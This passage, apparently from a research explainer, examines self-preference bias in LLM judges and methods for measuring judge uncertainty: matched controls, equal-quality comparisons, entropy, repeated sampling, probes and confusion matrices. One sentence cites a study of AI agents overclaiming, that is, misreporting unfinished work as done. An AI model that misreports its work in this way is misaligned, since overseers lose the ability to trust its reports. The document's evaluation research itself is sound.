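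The 89.6% figure also changes meaning between statements of the result. In the paper's abstract, it is a possible reduction in measurement error, while in the conclusion it implies that only 10.4% of self-preference bias exceeds the control. In the abstract on the website of the International Conference on Machine Learning, Roytburg and colleagues write that about half of the examples remain significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". The most natural reading is that the significant results contain most of the self-preference, which is nearly the opposite claim. In their summary for lay readers, they write that the signature of true self-preference is "absent in 89.6% of reported instances", which can't be right if about half of the results are still significant. The figure comes close to matching the table only when read as the average relative reduction.

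A control measures how much of the judge's support for a worse answer is specific to its own text. It doesn't show why the judge also supports other models' worse answers, so calling the cause "uncertainty" overstates the result. The judge may be guessing, but it may also share a common misconception with the other models, or prefer a confident style to a correct but clumsy solution. The oracle label may also be wrong.

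In some of the detailed results, the judges were confidently wrong rather than guessing. When the reference response came from Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions on MATH500 an average probability of 99.6% and the controls 94.7%. When the reference came from Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-32B gave its own wrong answers on MMLU 99.9% and the controls 91.4%. Both judges were nearly as wrong about other models' answers as about their own. One possible explanation is that a weak model's correct answer often comes with poor reasoning, which leads the judge to reject it. Such cases are probably few, but they show that a verdict can be confident and still free of favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues also report similar entropy for judges' own answers and the controls, but that correlation doesn't establish that uncertainty caused the errors.

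### Comparing answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* measures which answer a judge favours when its own and another model's are about equally good, rather than whether it favours its own answer when that answer is worse. Twenty newer models, including Claude-Sonnet-4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4-Fast, answered the same 100 AlpacaEval questions. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25, the smallest step on the scale. For example, two explanations of how to clean a showerhead with a bag of vinegar count as equal because they scored 9.25 and 9.375.

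Each judge compared its own answer with equally good answers from other models, in both orders. The researchers counted a win only if the judge picked its own answer both times, and they call the share of such wins the PIR, for Probabilistic Inclination Ratio. They then had the judge compare pairs of answers by two other models, where both answers were as good as each other and as the judge's own. One answer in each pair served as the target, and the share of pairs in which the judge picked the target both times is the null baseline. The bias is the difference:

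bias = PIR − null baseline

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of comparisons. Its null baseline was 43.4%, so its bias was 30.7 points, the largest of any model. DeepSeek-V3.2 came next with 22.6 points. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 had the lowest bias, at −22.9 points, picking its own answer in only 19.3% of comparisons against a baseline of 42.2%. In all, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias close to zero.

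The average of the 20 biases is less than 2 points, similar to the average in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. An average over judges can be close to zero even if no judge is fair, because biases in opposite directions cancel out.

A judge that guesses could still distort these results, so the researchers tested each judge on 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points and required it to pick the better answer in 80% of them. Thirteen of the 20 judges passed. Six of these favoured themselves by more than 8 points, so even judges that could grade competently showed self-preference. GLM-4.5-Air, which failed, picked the better answer in only 52% of the pairs, no better than chance. Its other verdicts don't look random, however. Its null baseline was 41.5%, and since either answer in a pair can be the target, it must have picked the same answer in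 both orders in about 83% of the pairs. It had steady preferences, but they apparently had little to do with quality.

A bias near zero on this measure doesn't always show that a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B's PIR and null baseline were both 0.7%, but it changed its choice in nearly every pair when the order changed, which left almost no firm verdicts from which to measure a preference.

### How equal the equal pairs are

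Whether two answers count as equal in quality depends on the two models that scored them. The models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point threshold that separates equal pairs from unequal ones. Averaging the two scores reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Three experts also sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and the automatic method agreed with them on 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable, since the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, but the method still disagreed with the experts on a fifth of the pairs.

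Noisy scores can also create an apparent bias. Suppose a strong model's answers usually deserve a 9 and a weak model's a 7, but on one question both score 8. The strong model's score is probably a little too low and the weak model's a little too high, so the strong model's answer is probably still better. A strong judge that prefers its own answer here is probably right, but the test counts the choice towards self-preference. A weak judge would seem biased against itself for the same reason. The null baseline doesn't correct for this, because its target is as likely to be the stronger model's answer as the weaker one's.

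This problem can't explain all the results, because Claude-Sonnet-4.5 wrote some of the best answers but had the most negative bias, and there was no clear correlation between a model's quality and its bias. The main conclusions also held at thresholds between 0 and 0.75 points. Still, the sizes of the individual biases are less certain than their confidence intervals suggest, since those intervals account for sampling error but not matching errors.

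### Why the two methods can disagree

Three Llama models appear in both studies, and the results don't always agree. Roytburg and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own wrong answers on MMLU by 23.3 points, while the equal-quality test gave it a bias of −15.1. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval questions, and the results were +6.8 and −6.0 points.

The two methods give different results partly because they use different verdicts. In the matched-control test, the judge's answer is worse than the reference response, so a bias has to overcome a difference in quality. In the equal-quality test there should be no such difference. In the sigmoid model of a verdict, the extra credit that raises the judge's probability of choosing its own answer by 12 percentage points when the answers are equally good raises it by only about 3 when its own answer is far worse (δ = −3).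 A judge could therefore favour itself in close contests and still reject its own bad answers. This would explain a larger bias in the equal-quality test, but not a change of sign.

The scoring rules may account for some of the reversals. Suppose a judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.95 when that answer comes first and 0.25 when it comes second. The average is 0.60, so Roytburg and colleagues would record a slight preference for the judge's own answer. The equal-quality test would record no win, because the judge changed its choice when the order changed. Llama-3.1-8B often changed its choice in this way. Its null baseline of 8.0% implies that it picked the same answer in both orders in only about 16% of pairs, so its bias of −6.0 points reflects an unusual minority of its verdicts.

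The tasks also differ. MMLU depends heavily on subject knowledge, so a judge that has a fact wrong will prefer its own wrong answer to a correct one. This can't happen with a request for a poem, which has no wrong answer. Llama-3.3-70B might therefore favour its own answers to factual questions it gets wrong while preferring other models' prose.

Neither method can fully separate authorship from style. Suppose a judge prefers bulleted lists and always writes them. It will prefer its own answers to equally good ones without lists, but it would prefer the same lists from anyone else. Subtracting the null baseline removes only part of this effect, because the judge's own answer always has a list, while the target in a null pair has one only some of the time. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* nonetheless describes the baseline as removing such tastes. The matched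 control has the same weakness if the other models write in a different style. For someone building a ranking, the bias is real whether it comes from authorship or style, but hiding the author's name would not remove a bias caused by style.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of whether judges favour models from their own family, tries to measure this kind of familiarity directly. It uses the judge's token probabilities to calculate how probable each answer is, then examines how much the family preference changes after accounting for this. The same measurement could show how much of an excess comes from familiarity alone.

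Another option is to keep the answer the same and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compares the rank that a model gives its own answer with the average rank that other models give it. Both ranks are for the same text, so this avoids the differences in quality and style that can exist between an answer and its matched control. However, the judges may have different preferences. A model that prefers short answers will rank its own short answers highly even if it doesn't recognise them as its own.

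Like Roytburg and colleagues, Pombal and colleagues keep the judge and change the answers, but their judges grade against a list of criteria. They divide the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passes other models' answers. On medical conversations, this ratio was 1.54 for GPT-5 and 0.71 for Llama Maverick. When they excluded the judge's own model family from the vote that supplied the labels, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67. The ratio for a GPT model with 120 billion parameters, which had appeared fair, rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

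## Measuring how unsure the judge was

A matched control shows whether a judge favours its own answers on average, but it requires an oracle label and extra comparisons. An uncertainty measure estimates how unsure the judge is about a single verdict as it produces that verdict. Researchers obtain such measures in five main ways. The compute estimates below assume that the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders.

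| Signal | Access needed | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict probability and entropy | Token probabilities | 2 short calls |
| Agreement across repeated runs | Text only | 2 calls per repeat |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 2 slightly longer calls |
| Probe on hidden states | Internal states of the model | 2 calls, after training on labelled verdicts |
| Confusion matrix | Token probabilities | 12 calls |

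### Verdict probability and entropy

The verdict probability takes the least compute to obtain, but a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may have several tokens for the same letter, such as "A" with and without a leading space. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities of all such variants before comparing two options, and a judge's verdict letters need the same summing. The total before rescaling is also worth storing. If the two letters together get only 40% of the probability, the judge was probably about to write something else, and the rescaled figure hides this.

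Let p be the rescaled probability that the judge picks its own answer. The verdict entropy in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.6, the two terms of the entropy are 0.44 and 0.53, which sum to 0.97 bits. With only two options, ranking verdicts by certainty gives the same order whether certainty is measured by entropy or by the probability of the chosen answer, so an evaluator who flags the least certain tenth will flag the same verdicts with either measure.

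A judge that scores answers one at a time assigns a probability to each possible score. Suppose it gives one answer 4 points with a probability of 0.9 and 3 points with 0.1, and another answer 4 points with 0.5, 3 with 0.4 and 2 with 0.1. The written score is 4 both times, but the expected scores, which are averages weighted by probability, are 3.9 and 3.4. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) uses expected scores on a 100-point scale. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this reduced the share of pairs in which the scores contradicted the pairwise verdict from 23.3% to 14.9%. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James et al., 2026) also found that using the whole distribution usually beat taking the most likely score, although the best score range depended on the judge and the dataset.

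Anyone reimplementing the TrustJudge formula should check its inputs, because the printed version applies an exponential to probabilities. On a 100-point scale, a score the judge was completely certain of would then get a weight of less than 3%. The accompanying text describes the inputs as logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, and the formula works with those.

### Combining the two orders

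Suppose a judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 when that answer comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. An evaluator could average the probabilities and then compute the entropy, or compute two entropies and average those:

- Average first: (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6, and H(0.6) = 0.97 bits.
- Entropy first: H(0.9) = 0.47 and H(0.3) = 0.88, with a mean of 0.68 bits.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages the probabilities from the two orders before computing the entropy. It calls the result Bidirectional Preference Entropy and uses it to decide which verdicts to accept. A more extreme case shows why averaging first matters. If a judge always gives the first answer a probability of 0.95, whatever the answers contain, each verdict has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the mean of the two entropies makes the judge look confident. When the probabilities are averaged first,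 the judge's own answer gets 0.95 in one order and 0.05 in the other, for an average of 0.5. The entropy is then 1 bit, which correctly shows that the judge has no preference between the two answers.

The entropy of the averaged probability is never lower than the mean of the separate entropies. The difference, 0.30 bits in the first example, measures how much the verdict depends on the order. It is worth storing because Bidirectional Preference Entropy alone can't distinguish a judge that gives 0.9 and 0.3 from one that gives 0.6 both times. The first judge is sensitive to position, while the second is unsure in either order.

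Another way to remove a position effect is to average the judge's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of its probabilities. In the sigmoid model of a verdict, a preference for the first answer would add a constant to the log-odds in one order and subtract it in the other, so averaging would cancel it exactly. In the example, this gives a probability of 0.66 and an entropy of 0.92 bits, which is slightly more confident than the 0.6 and 0.97 bits from averaging probabilities. By design, Bidirectional Preference Entropy counts disagreement between the orders as uncertainty, which is more cautious.

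Badshah and colleagues tested how well each signal separates correct verdicts from wrong ones, using 2,000 comparisons with human labels from each of three benchmarks. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The results for MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, were:

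| Judge | Probability, one order | Both orders averaged | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.658 | 0.685 | 0.497 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.704 | 0.777 | 0.450 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.706 | 0.729 | 0.457 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.741 | 0.744 | 0.484 |

Averaging helped in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, but for Llama-3.1-70B the gain was always below 0.01. The judges' accuracy also rose slightly, because averaging sometimes reverses the verdict. Even the best AUROC in the study, 0.822, leaves many confident errors. These figures cover errors of every kind, not only favouritism.

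### Verdicts that can be ties

Some prompts let the judge answer T for a tie, which complicates the calculation. Badshah and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only A and B and leaving out comparisons that humans called ties. If the prompt allows ties, ignoring T and rescaling the probabilities of A and B can be misleading. Suppose the judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.3, the reference response 0.1 and a tie 0.6. Rescaling raises the probability of its own answer to 0.75, which looks like a fairly firm preference, although the judge would usually have declared a tie.

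Entropy over all three outcomes avoids this. Its maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so a threshold chosen for two options no longer applies. It also splits into two useful parts. If t is the probability of a tie and q is the rescaled probability of the judge's own answer, then:

H(own, reference, tie) = H(t) + (1 − t) · H(q)

In the example this is 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.81, or about 1.30 bits. The first term measures how unsure the judge is whether there is a winner, and the second measures how unsure it is which answer wins. A judge that gives T a probability of 0.98 has low total entropy because it is confident the answers are equal. That verdict doesn't favour the judge's own answer, so an evaluator should count it separately.

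Wang and colleagues handle ties by adding the probabilities of each outcome across the two orders and taking the outcome with the highest total. Suppose that in one order the judge assigns a probability of 0.50 to its own answer, 0.20 to the reference and 0.30 to a tie, and in the other order it assigns 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35. The usual rule would record a tie, because the two verdicts disagree. The totals are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.65, so the judge's own answer wins under Wang and colleagues' rule.

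One test of the rule was how often a judge contradicted itself, for example by preferring X to Y and Y to Z but not X to Z. With the rule, the share of five-answer sets with a contradiction fell from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 54.7% to 17.8% for Llama-3.2-3B. Part of this improvement is probably mechanical, because most of the contradictions involved ties, such as X equal to Y and Y equal to Z but X better than Z, and declaring fewer ties leaves fewer chances for them. Agreement with the human-checked labels rose only from 80.4% to 81.6% for the larger judge, but by almost seven points for the smaller one.

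A consistent verdict can also be very uncertain. In the example with totals of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.65, the rule picks a winner even though the entropy of the averaged probabilities is almost at its maximum of 1.58 bits. An evaluator looking for doubtful verdicts should therefore keep the entropy along with the verdict.

### Judges that reason first

The calculations so far assume that the judge writes its verdict first, but many judges now reason at length before giving one. Such a judge has often already stated in its reasoning that one answer is better, and the final letter repeats that conclusion. The letter can then have a probability close to 1 even if the judge could easily have reasoned its way to the opposite verdict.

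Suppose a judge's reasoning favours its own answer in six runs out of ten, and the final letter then gets a probability of 0.99 in every run. The entropy of any single verdict is 0.08 bits. Across runs, however, the judge picks its own answer about 60% of the time, which corresponds to 0.97 bits. The general relationship is:

total entropy = average entropy of the final token + information that the reasoning gives about the verdict

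In this case the reasoning accounts for 0.89 of the 0.97 bits, and reading the final token in a single run would miss that part. The remedy is similar to the one for the two orders. The evaluator runs the reasoning several times in each order and averages the final probabilities before computing the entropy. This takes far more computation than reading one letter, because each run produces a long text.

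Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, provide indirect evidence that token probabilities lose much of their value in reasoning judges. They tested seven such judges on JudgeBench, whose pairs each contain a correct and an incorrect answer to a problem in fields such as mathematics or coding. Token entropy had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.51 for five of the judges, about what chance would give, and 0.60 and 0.64 for the other two. The weakest judges were right barely more than half the time, which left little for any measure of uncertainty to detect. But this can't explain the result for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which was right about 80% of the time. Its token entropy had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.69 for its stated confidence, which evidently carried some information about the judge's errors that token entropy didn't capture. The comparison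 doesn't include the same judges without reasoning, so it can't show that reasoning caused the problem.

Asking the judge for its letter without reasoning would give a more informative probability, but the judge behaves differently when it doesn't reason. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that harmful self-preference was generally lower when judges reasoned first, so uncertainty measured without reasoning may not apply to the verdicts an evaluator actually uses.

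Training a model to reason can also make its verdicts less consistent. Wang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version further trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The original's verdicts contained a contradiction in 20.3% of four-answer sets, compared with 44.6% for the reasoning version. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics damaged the reasoning version's ability to judge. Its probabilities were still useful, since adding them up across orders reduced the share of sets with a contradiction to 11.4%.

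### Access to token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its token probabilities. For a commercial model, access depends on what the provider's interface returns. Wang and colleagues applied their probability-based rule to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, which implies that OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for both models at the time. The studies of judge uncertainty mostly use open models from 2024 and 2025, and they don't establish which commercial models still return probabilities in late 2026. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not work with judges available only through an interface.

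An evaluator can send one test request to check whether a judge's interface returns probabilities for both verdict letters at the position of the verdict. The interface may return only the few most probable tokens, so the losing letter can be missing when the judge is confident. That letter's probability is then no higher than the smallest one returned, and this bound is often precise enough. If the interface returns no probabilities, the evaluator has to rely on the judge's text.

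### Agreement across repeated runs

The simplest text-only method is to ask the same question many times and count the verdicts. Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If the judge writes only a letter, the share of runs at this setting in which it picks its own answer estimates its probability of doing so. A lower temperature exaggerates the judge's confidence. At 0.7, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.64 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.96. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so repeating the question shows almost nothing about how unsure the judge was.

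The estimate from repeated runs is also imprecise. If the judge gives a verdict with probability p, the standard error after K runs is √(p(1 − p)/K). For p = 0.6 and ten runs, this is about 0.15, so the estimate could easily be off by that much. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 96 runs. When p = 0.9, the judge will give that verdict in all ten runs about 35% of the time, and the measured entropy will be zero instead of the true 0.47 bits. For a judge that doesn't reason, two calls give a more precise estimate than dozens of samples when token probabilities are available.

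Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how stable repeated verdicts are. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. The flip rate is the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict) / (all runs)

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but it varied widely between questions. For each judge, the median was 6% or less, while 28% of the questions had a flip rate above 20%. One question reached 56%. Rates above 50% are possible because the judge could also declare a tie. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in how the provider's servers do the computation.

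A single run matched the majority of the 50 runs 86.6% of the time. On average, three runs matched it about 90% of the time and 11 runs 95%. According to the abstract, high-variance questions need 15 runs to reach 95%, but in the detailed results 15 runs reach only 90% on those questions, and even 50 aren't enough for 95%. The questions that an uncertainty flag is supposed to find, those on which the judge is least certain, therefore need the most runs. Yagubyan suggests screening every question with 5 to 10 runs and giving the borderline ones 20 to 50.

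These numbers may not apply to other judges. The study covers few questions and two small models from one provider, and Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. He also randomised the order of the answers, so some flips may come from position effects rather than sampling. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by running each order equally often and counting the results for each order separately. One answer in every pair came from GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the judges, and Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference may have influenced its verdicts.

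Some newer judges give almost the same verdicts every time. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents had honestly reported unfinished work. It judged each of 774 cases eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 705 cases (91%). This task differs from choosing the better of two answers, but if pairwise verdicts are as stable, a few repeats will give most questions the same maximum confidence, so confidence can't be used to rank them. Even when all eight verdicts agree, the probability of a different verdict on another run could still be as high as about 30%.

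Agreement can also be high when the judge is wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had a panel of model judges predict the winners of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users. On the 31 tests included in both of two separate runs, every unanimous prediction in the later run matched the earlier one. But the unanimous predictions agreed with the real outcomes slightly less than expected by chance (kappa = −0.10). The sample was too small to show that the panel had no skill, but the result illustrates the risk. If a judge consistently prefers its own answers, more runs will make the biased verdict look more reliable.

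Varying the prompt can reveal some instability that repeating it misses. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Badshah and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, which they call simulated annotators. The judge imitates five people, each with different example judgments, and the method measures how often they agree. In their tests, it separated right from wrong verdicts less well than Bidirectional Preference Entropy on every benchmark. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, simulated annotators had an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.777 for Bidirectional Preference Entropy.

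### Stated confidence

A judge can also state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model and uses only a few extra tokens. But in the tests by Badshah and colleagues, the stated numbers were no better than chance at separating right from wrong verdicts, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.50 in all 12 combinations.

Stated confidence sometimes looked well calibrated. A common measure, the expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Badshah and colleagues claim that their entropy measure has a lower error than stated confidence in most settings, but their results show this in only 5 of the 12 settings. Even when stated confidence has a low error, it may not be useful for flagging doubtful verdicts. A judge that always states 77% and is right 77% of the time has no calibration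 error, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong verdicts.

Stated confidence worked better in reasoning judges. Radharapu and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.69 for five of their seven judges, and 0.47 and 0.54 for the two 8-billion-parameter Llama judges. Asking the judges to mention any doubts while reasoning improved calibration, but they were still usually overconfident, especially on hard tasks.

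A related method has the model check its own decision. The prompt shows the model the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is correct, and the evaluator reads the probability that it replies "True" rather than "False". This needs one extra call and access to token probabilities. Phalod compared this method with the model's average probability per token for its chosen answer on multiple-choice questions, and the results were very uneven. For Qwen2.5-7B, the method raised the AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, but only from 0.593 to 0.667 on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.562 to 0.363, which means the model tended to be more confident about its wrong answers than about its right ones.

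The TruthfulQA results are more relevant to self-preference. A model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it when it checks its answer. A judge that prefers its own wrong solution because it mistakes it for a correct one may confirm its verdict for the same reason. Phalod didn't test judges, so this is an inference.

### Probes on hidden states

A model's hidden states are the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer on the way to the next token. They may contain information about the reliability of a verdict that the final probabilities don't show. A linear probe tries to extract it with a weighted sum:

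estimated chance of being right = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the last token, and the weights w and the constant b come from training. Radharapu and colleagues trained such probes on 4,000 verdicts with known labels, half from tasks with checkable answers and half from human preferences. They compared each estimate with 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, and chose the weights that minimised the average squared difference. This average, called the Brier score, penalises confident errors heavily. Training the probes didn't change the judge itself. Probes on middle layers worked best.

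The researchers compared the probe with the judge's stated confidence and with the share of ten runs that supported the majority verdict. The table shows the expected calibration error, in percentage points, for two of their judges. Part of the probe's training data came from the same collection as the answer-key tasks, but none came from JudgeBench or RewardBench. These judges are usually right on RewardBench.

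| Judge and test | Stated confidence | Ten-run majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, answer-key tasks | 13.1 | 20.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 32B, answer-key tasks | 10.8 | 13.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 14.5 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 10.7 | 19.8 | 5.9 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The probe's estimates were much closer to the judges' real accuracy on the answer-key tasks and on JudgeBench, and they took about a tenth of the computation that ten runs need. On RewardBench the probe's estimates were worse because they were too low. The probe had probably learned how often verdicts are right on harder tasks and applied that rate to an easier one. Radharapu and colleagues consider low estimates an advantage where trusting a wrong verdict would do serious harm, although low estimates would also send many sound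 verdicts to review.

The probe was better calibrated than stated confidence, but not much better at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, its AUROC for the Llama judge was 0.581, compared with 0.580 for stated confidence. For the Qwen judge, it was 0.712 compared with 0.692. The probe would therefore help an evaluator a lot in estimating the error rate of a set of verdicts, but only a little in picking out the wrong ones.

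Probes also need access to the model's internal states, so in practice they can only be used on open-weight models or by the developers of closed ones. They must be trained on labelled verdicts, which are easy to get from answer keys, but a probe trained on mathematics may not work for essays. The probe may also need retraining whenever the developer updates the judge.

### The confusion-matrix method

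Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, measure how easily a judge changes its mind. The judge first writes an argument for each possible verdict, as if that verdict were correct. It then receives each argument in turn, and the evaluator reads how probable each verdict has become. The results form a matrix, in which p_ij is the probability of verdict i after an argument for verdict j. The score of a verdict is its average over all the arguments:

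u_i = (p_i1 + p_i2 + … + p_in) / n

The method labels a verdict as low-uncertainty if exactly one score exceeds a chosen threshold and that score belongs to the judge's original choice.

Suppose a judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.95 after an argument for that answer and 0.85 after an argument for the reference response. The average is 0.90, so the judge favors its own answer after either argument. If the second probability were 0.10, the average would be about 0.53, and the judge would favor whichever answer the latest argument supported.

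With n options, the method takes n calls to write the arguments and n² to read the probabilities, so comparing two answers takes six calls. One call can return the probabilities of both letters, so an efficient version would need only four. The method requires token probabilities, so it isn't black-box in the strictest sense, despite the paper's title.

Wagner and colleagues tested it with three open models that rated single answers or summaries. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3-70B agreed with the human label in 91% of low-uncertainty cases and 50% of high-uncertainty ones, compared with 78% overall. On news summaries, the same judge's accuracy was 26% in low-uncertainty cases and 25% overall, so the uncertainty label barely helped. On the Feedback Collection dataset, all three models were right in every low-uncertainty case, but these made up less than 10% of the total.

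The impressive results are hard to interpret because the researchers searched for the best threshold separately for each model and dataset. A perfect score on a small group of cases is easier to get if the threshold can be adjusted until the group contains no errors. Some of the published probabilities are also puzzling. In one example with five options, each column adds up to almost 3, although the probabilities of five competing verdicts after the same argument can't add up to more than 1. Anyone who reuses the method should rescale each column first.

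This method could also label a biased verdict as low-uncertainty. If a judge keeps choosing its own worse answer after reading a good argument for the reference response, the matrix will have high values in a single row, which the method treats as a sign of low uncertainty.

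## Whether uncertainty tracks self-preference

Several of these measures separate right verdicts from wrong ones better than chance, but detecting self-preference also requires separating favouritism from ordinary mistakes. The matched control allows a comparison between the judge's uncertainty about its own worse answers and its uncertainty about other models' worse answers.

### Entropy for the judge's own answers and for the controls

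Roytburg and colleagues examined the questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than the reference response. For each judge and dataset, they computed the average verdict entropy for the judge's own answers and for the controls. They found a correlation of 0.85 between the two averages across the experiments. They conclude that a judge's confidence doesn't change when it evaluates itself, and that favouritism is therefore unlikely to be the source of its uncertainty.

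A correlation can't establish the first of these claims. Suppose three judges have average entropies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 bits for the controls, and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 bits for their own answers. The correlation is 1, although every judge is more certain about its own answers. A high correlation is also expected here, because both averages come from the same judge, questions and reference responses. The average difference between the two entropies would be more informative, but the main analysis gives only the correlation.

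A judge can favour its own answers even when the entropies are identical, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer the judge prefers. If a judge gives its own worse answer a probability of 0.7 in one comparison and the control 0.3 in another, the entropy is 0.88 bits in both, but the judge favours itself by 40 percentage points.

When Phi-3.5-Mini supplied the correct answers on MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 61.4% and the controls 36.9%, an excess self-preference of 24.5 percentage points. If every verdict had exactly the average probability, the entropies would be 0.96 and 0.95 bits, so an evaluator looking only at entropy would see almost no difference.

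In other results, the judge favoured itself with some confidence. When GPT-3.5 supplied the correct answers on MMLU, Qwen2.5-32B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 87.1% and the controls 56.8%. The average entropy of a set of verdicts can't exceed the entropy of their average probability, so the judge's entropy for its own answers averaged at most about 0.55 bits. A flag set to catch close verdicts would miss many of these. The numbers are rough, since the judge has only 66 such cases on MMLU across all seven opponents.

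### The entropy gap between easy and hard questions

In an appendix, Roytburg and colleagues examine an "entropy gap" but give no formula for it. The caption of their plot refers to an equation for the entropy on the controls, which doesn't contain a difference. Their main text describes the appendix as an analysis of easy and hard cases, so the gap is most likely:

entropy gap = average entropy when the judge's own answer is worse − average entropy when it is better

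A positive gap then means that the judge was less certain on questions where its own answer lost. If the gap is instead the entropy for the controls minus the entropy for the judge's own answers, the results bear much more directly on favouritism. Anyone building on these results should check the definition in the published code.

| Dataset | Experiments | Positive gaps | Mean gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
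| MATH500 | 11 | 7 | 0.108 |
| MBPP+ | 10 | 7 | 0.067 |
| MMLU | 11 | 9 | 0.086 |
| AlpacaEval | 8 | 6 | 0.121 |
| Translation | 3 | 3 | 0.103 |
| TruthfulQA | 3 | 3 | 0.252 |
| QuALITY | 3 | 1 | 0.015 |
| News summaries | 7 | 5 | about 0 |

The gap was positive in 41 of 56 experiments, so judges tended to be slightly less certain on questions where their own answer was worse. The difference was clearest on TruthfulQA. Roytburg and colleagues give an overall mean of 0.106 bits, but their figures for the separate datasets average only about 0.086 when weighted by the number of experiments. Either gap is small, since entropy rises by 0.09 bits when a judge's probability for its preferred answer falls from just 0.80 to 0.75.

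The correlation between the gap and harmful self-preference is only 0.25, so the gap accounts for about 6% of the variation between experiments. If the 56 experiments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.48, which includes zero. The actual interval is probably wider, because the same judges appear in several experiments.

Some of this weak correlation may also come from how the two quantities are calculated. The measure of harmful self-preference is the average probability that a judge gives its own worse answers, apparently before subtracting the control. This average was 0.5 or less in 46 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset in the main results. In that range, entropy rises with the probability. A judge that gives every losing answer a probability of 0.2 has an entropy of 0.72 bits, while one that gives them 0.4 has an entropy of 0.97 bits.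 The second judge looks more biased and less certain, even if it gives other models' losing answers the same probability as its own. Correlating uncertainty with the excess over the control would avoid most of this problem.

These are also comparisons between experiments, whereas a detector has to work on single verdicts. Suppose one judge's verdicts all have high entropy and often favour its own outputs, while another's all have low entropy and are fair. Entropy and bias rise together across the two judges, but entropy may be useless for finding the first judge's biased verdicts. Entropy could also work well within each judge but show no correlation with bias across judges, because some models give more extreme probabilities than others whatever they are judging.

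### How favouritism changes the entropy of a verdict

The sigmoid model of a verdict helps explain why a simple correlation might be weak. Suppose the judge's own answer is clearly worse, with a quality difference δ of −2, and b is again the extra credit it gives its own work:

| Extra credit b | Probability of own answer | Entropy (bits) | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.53 | Reference |
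| 1 | 0.27 | 0.84 | Reference |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Neither |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.84 | Own |
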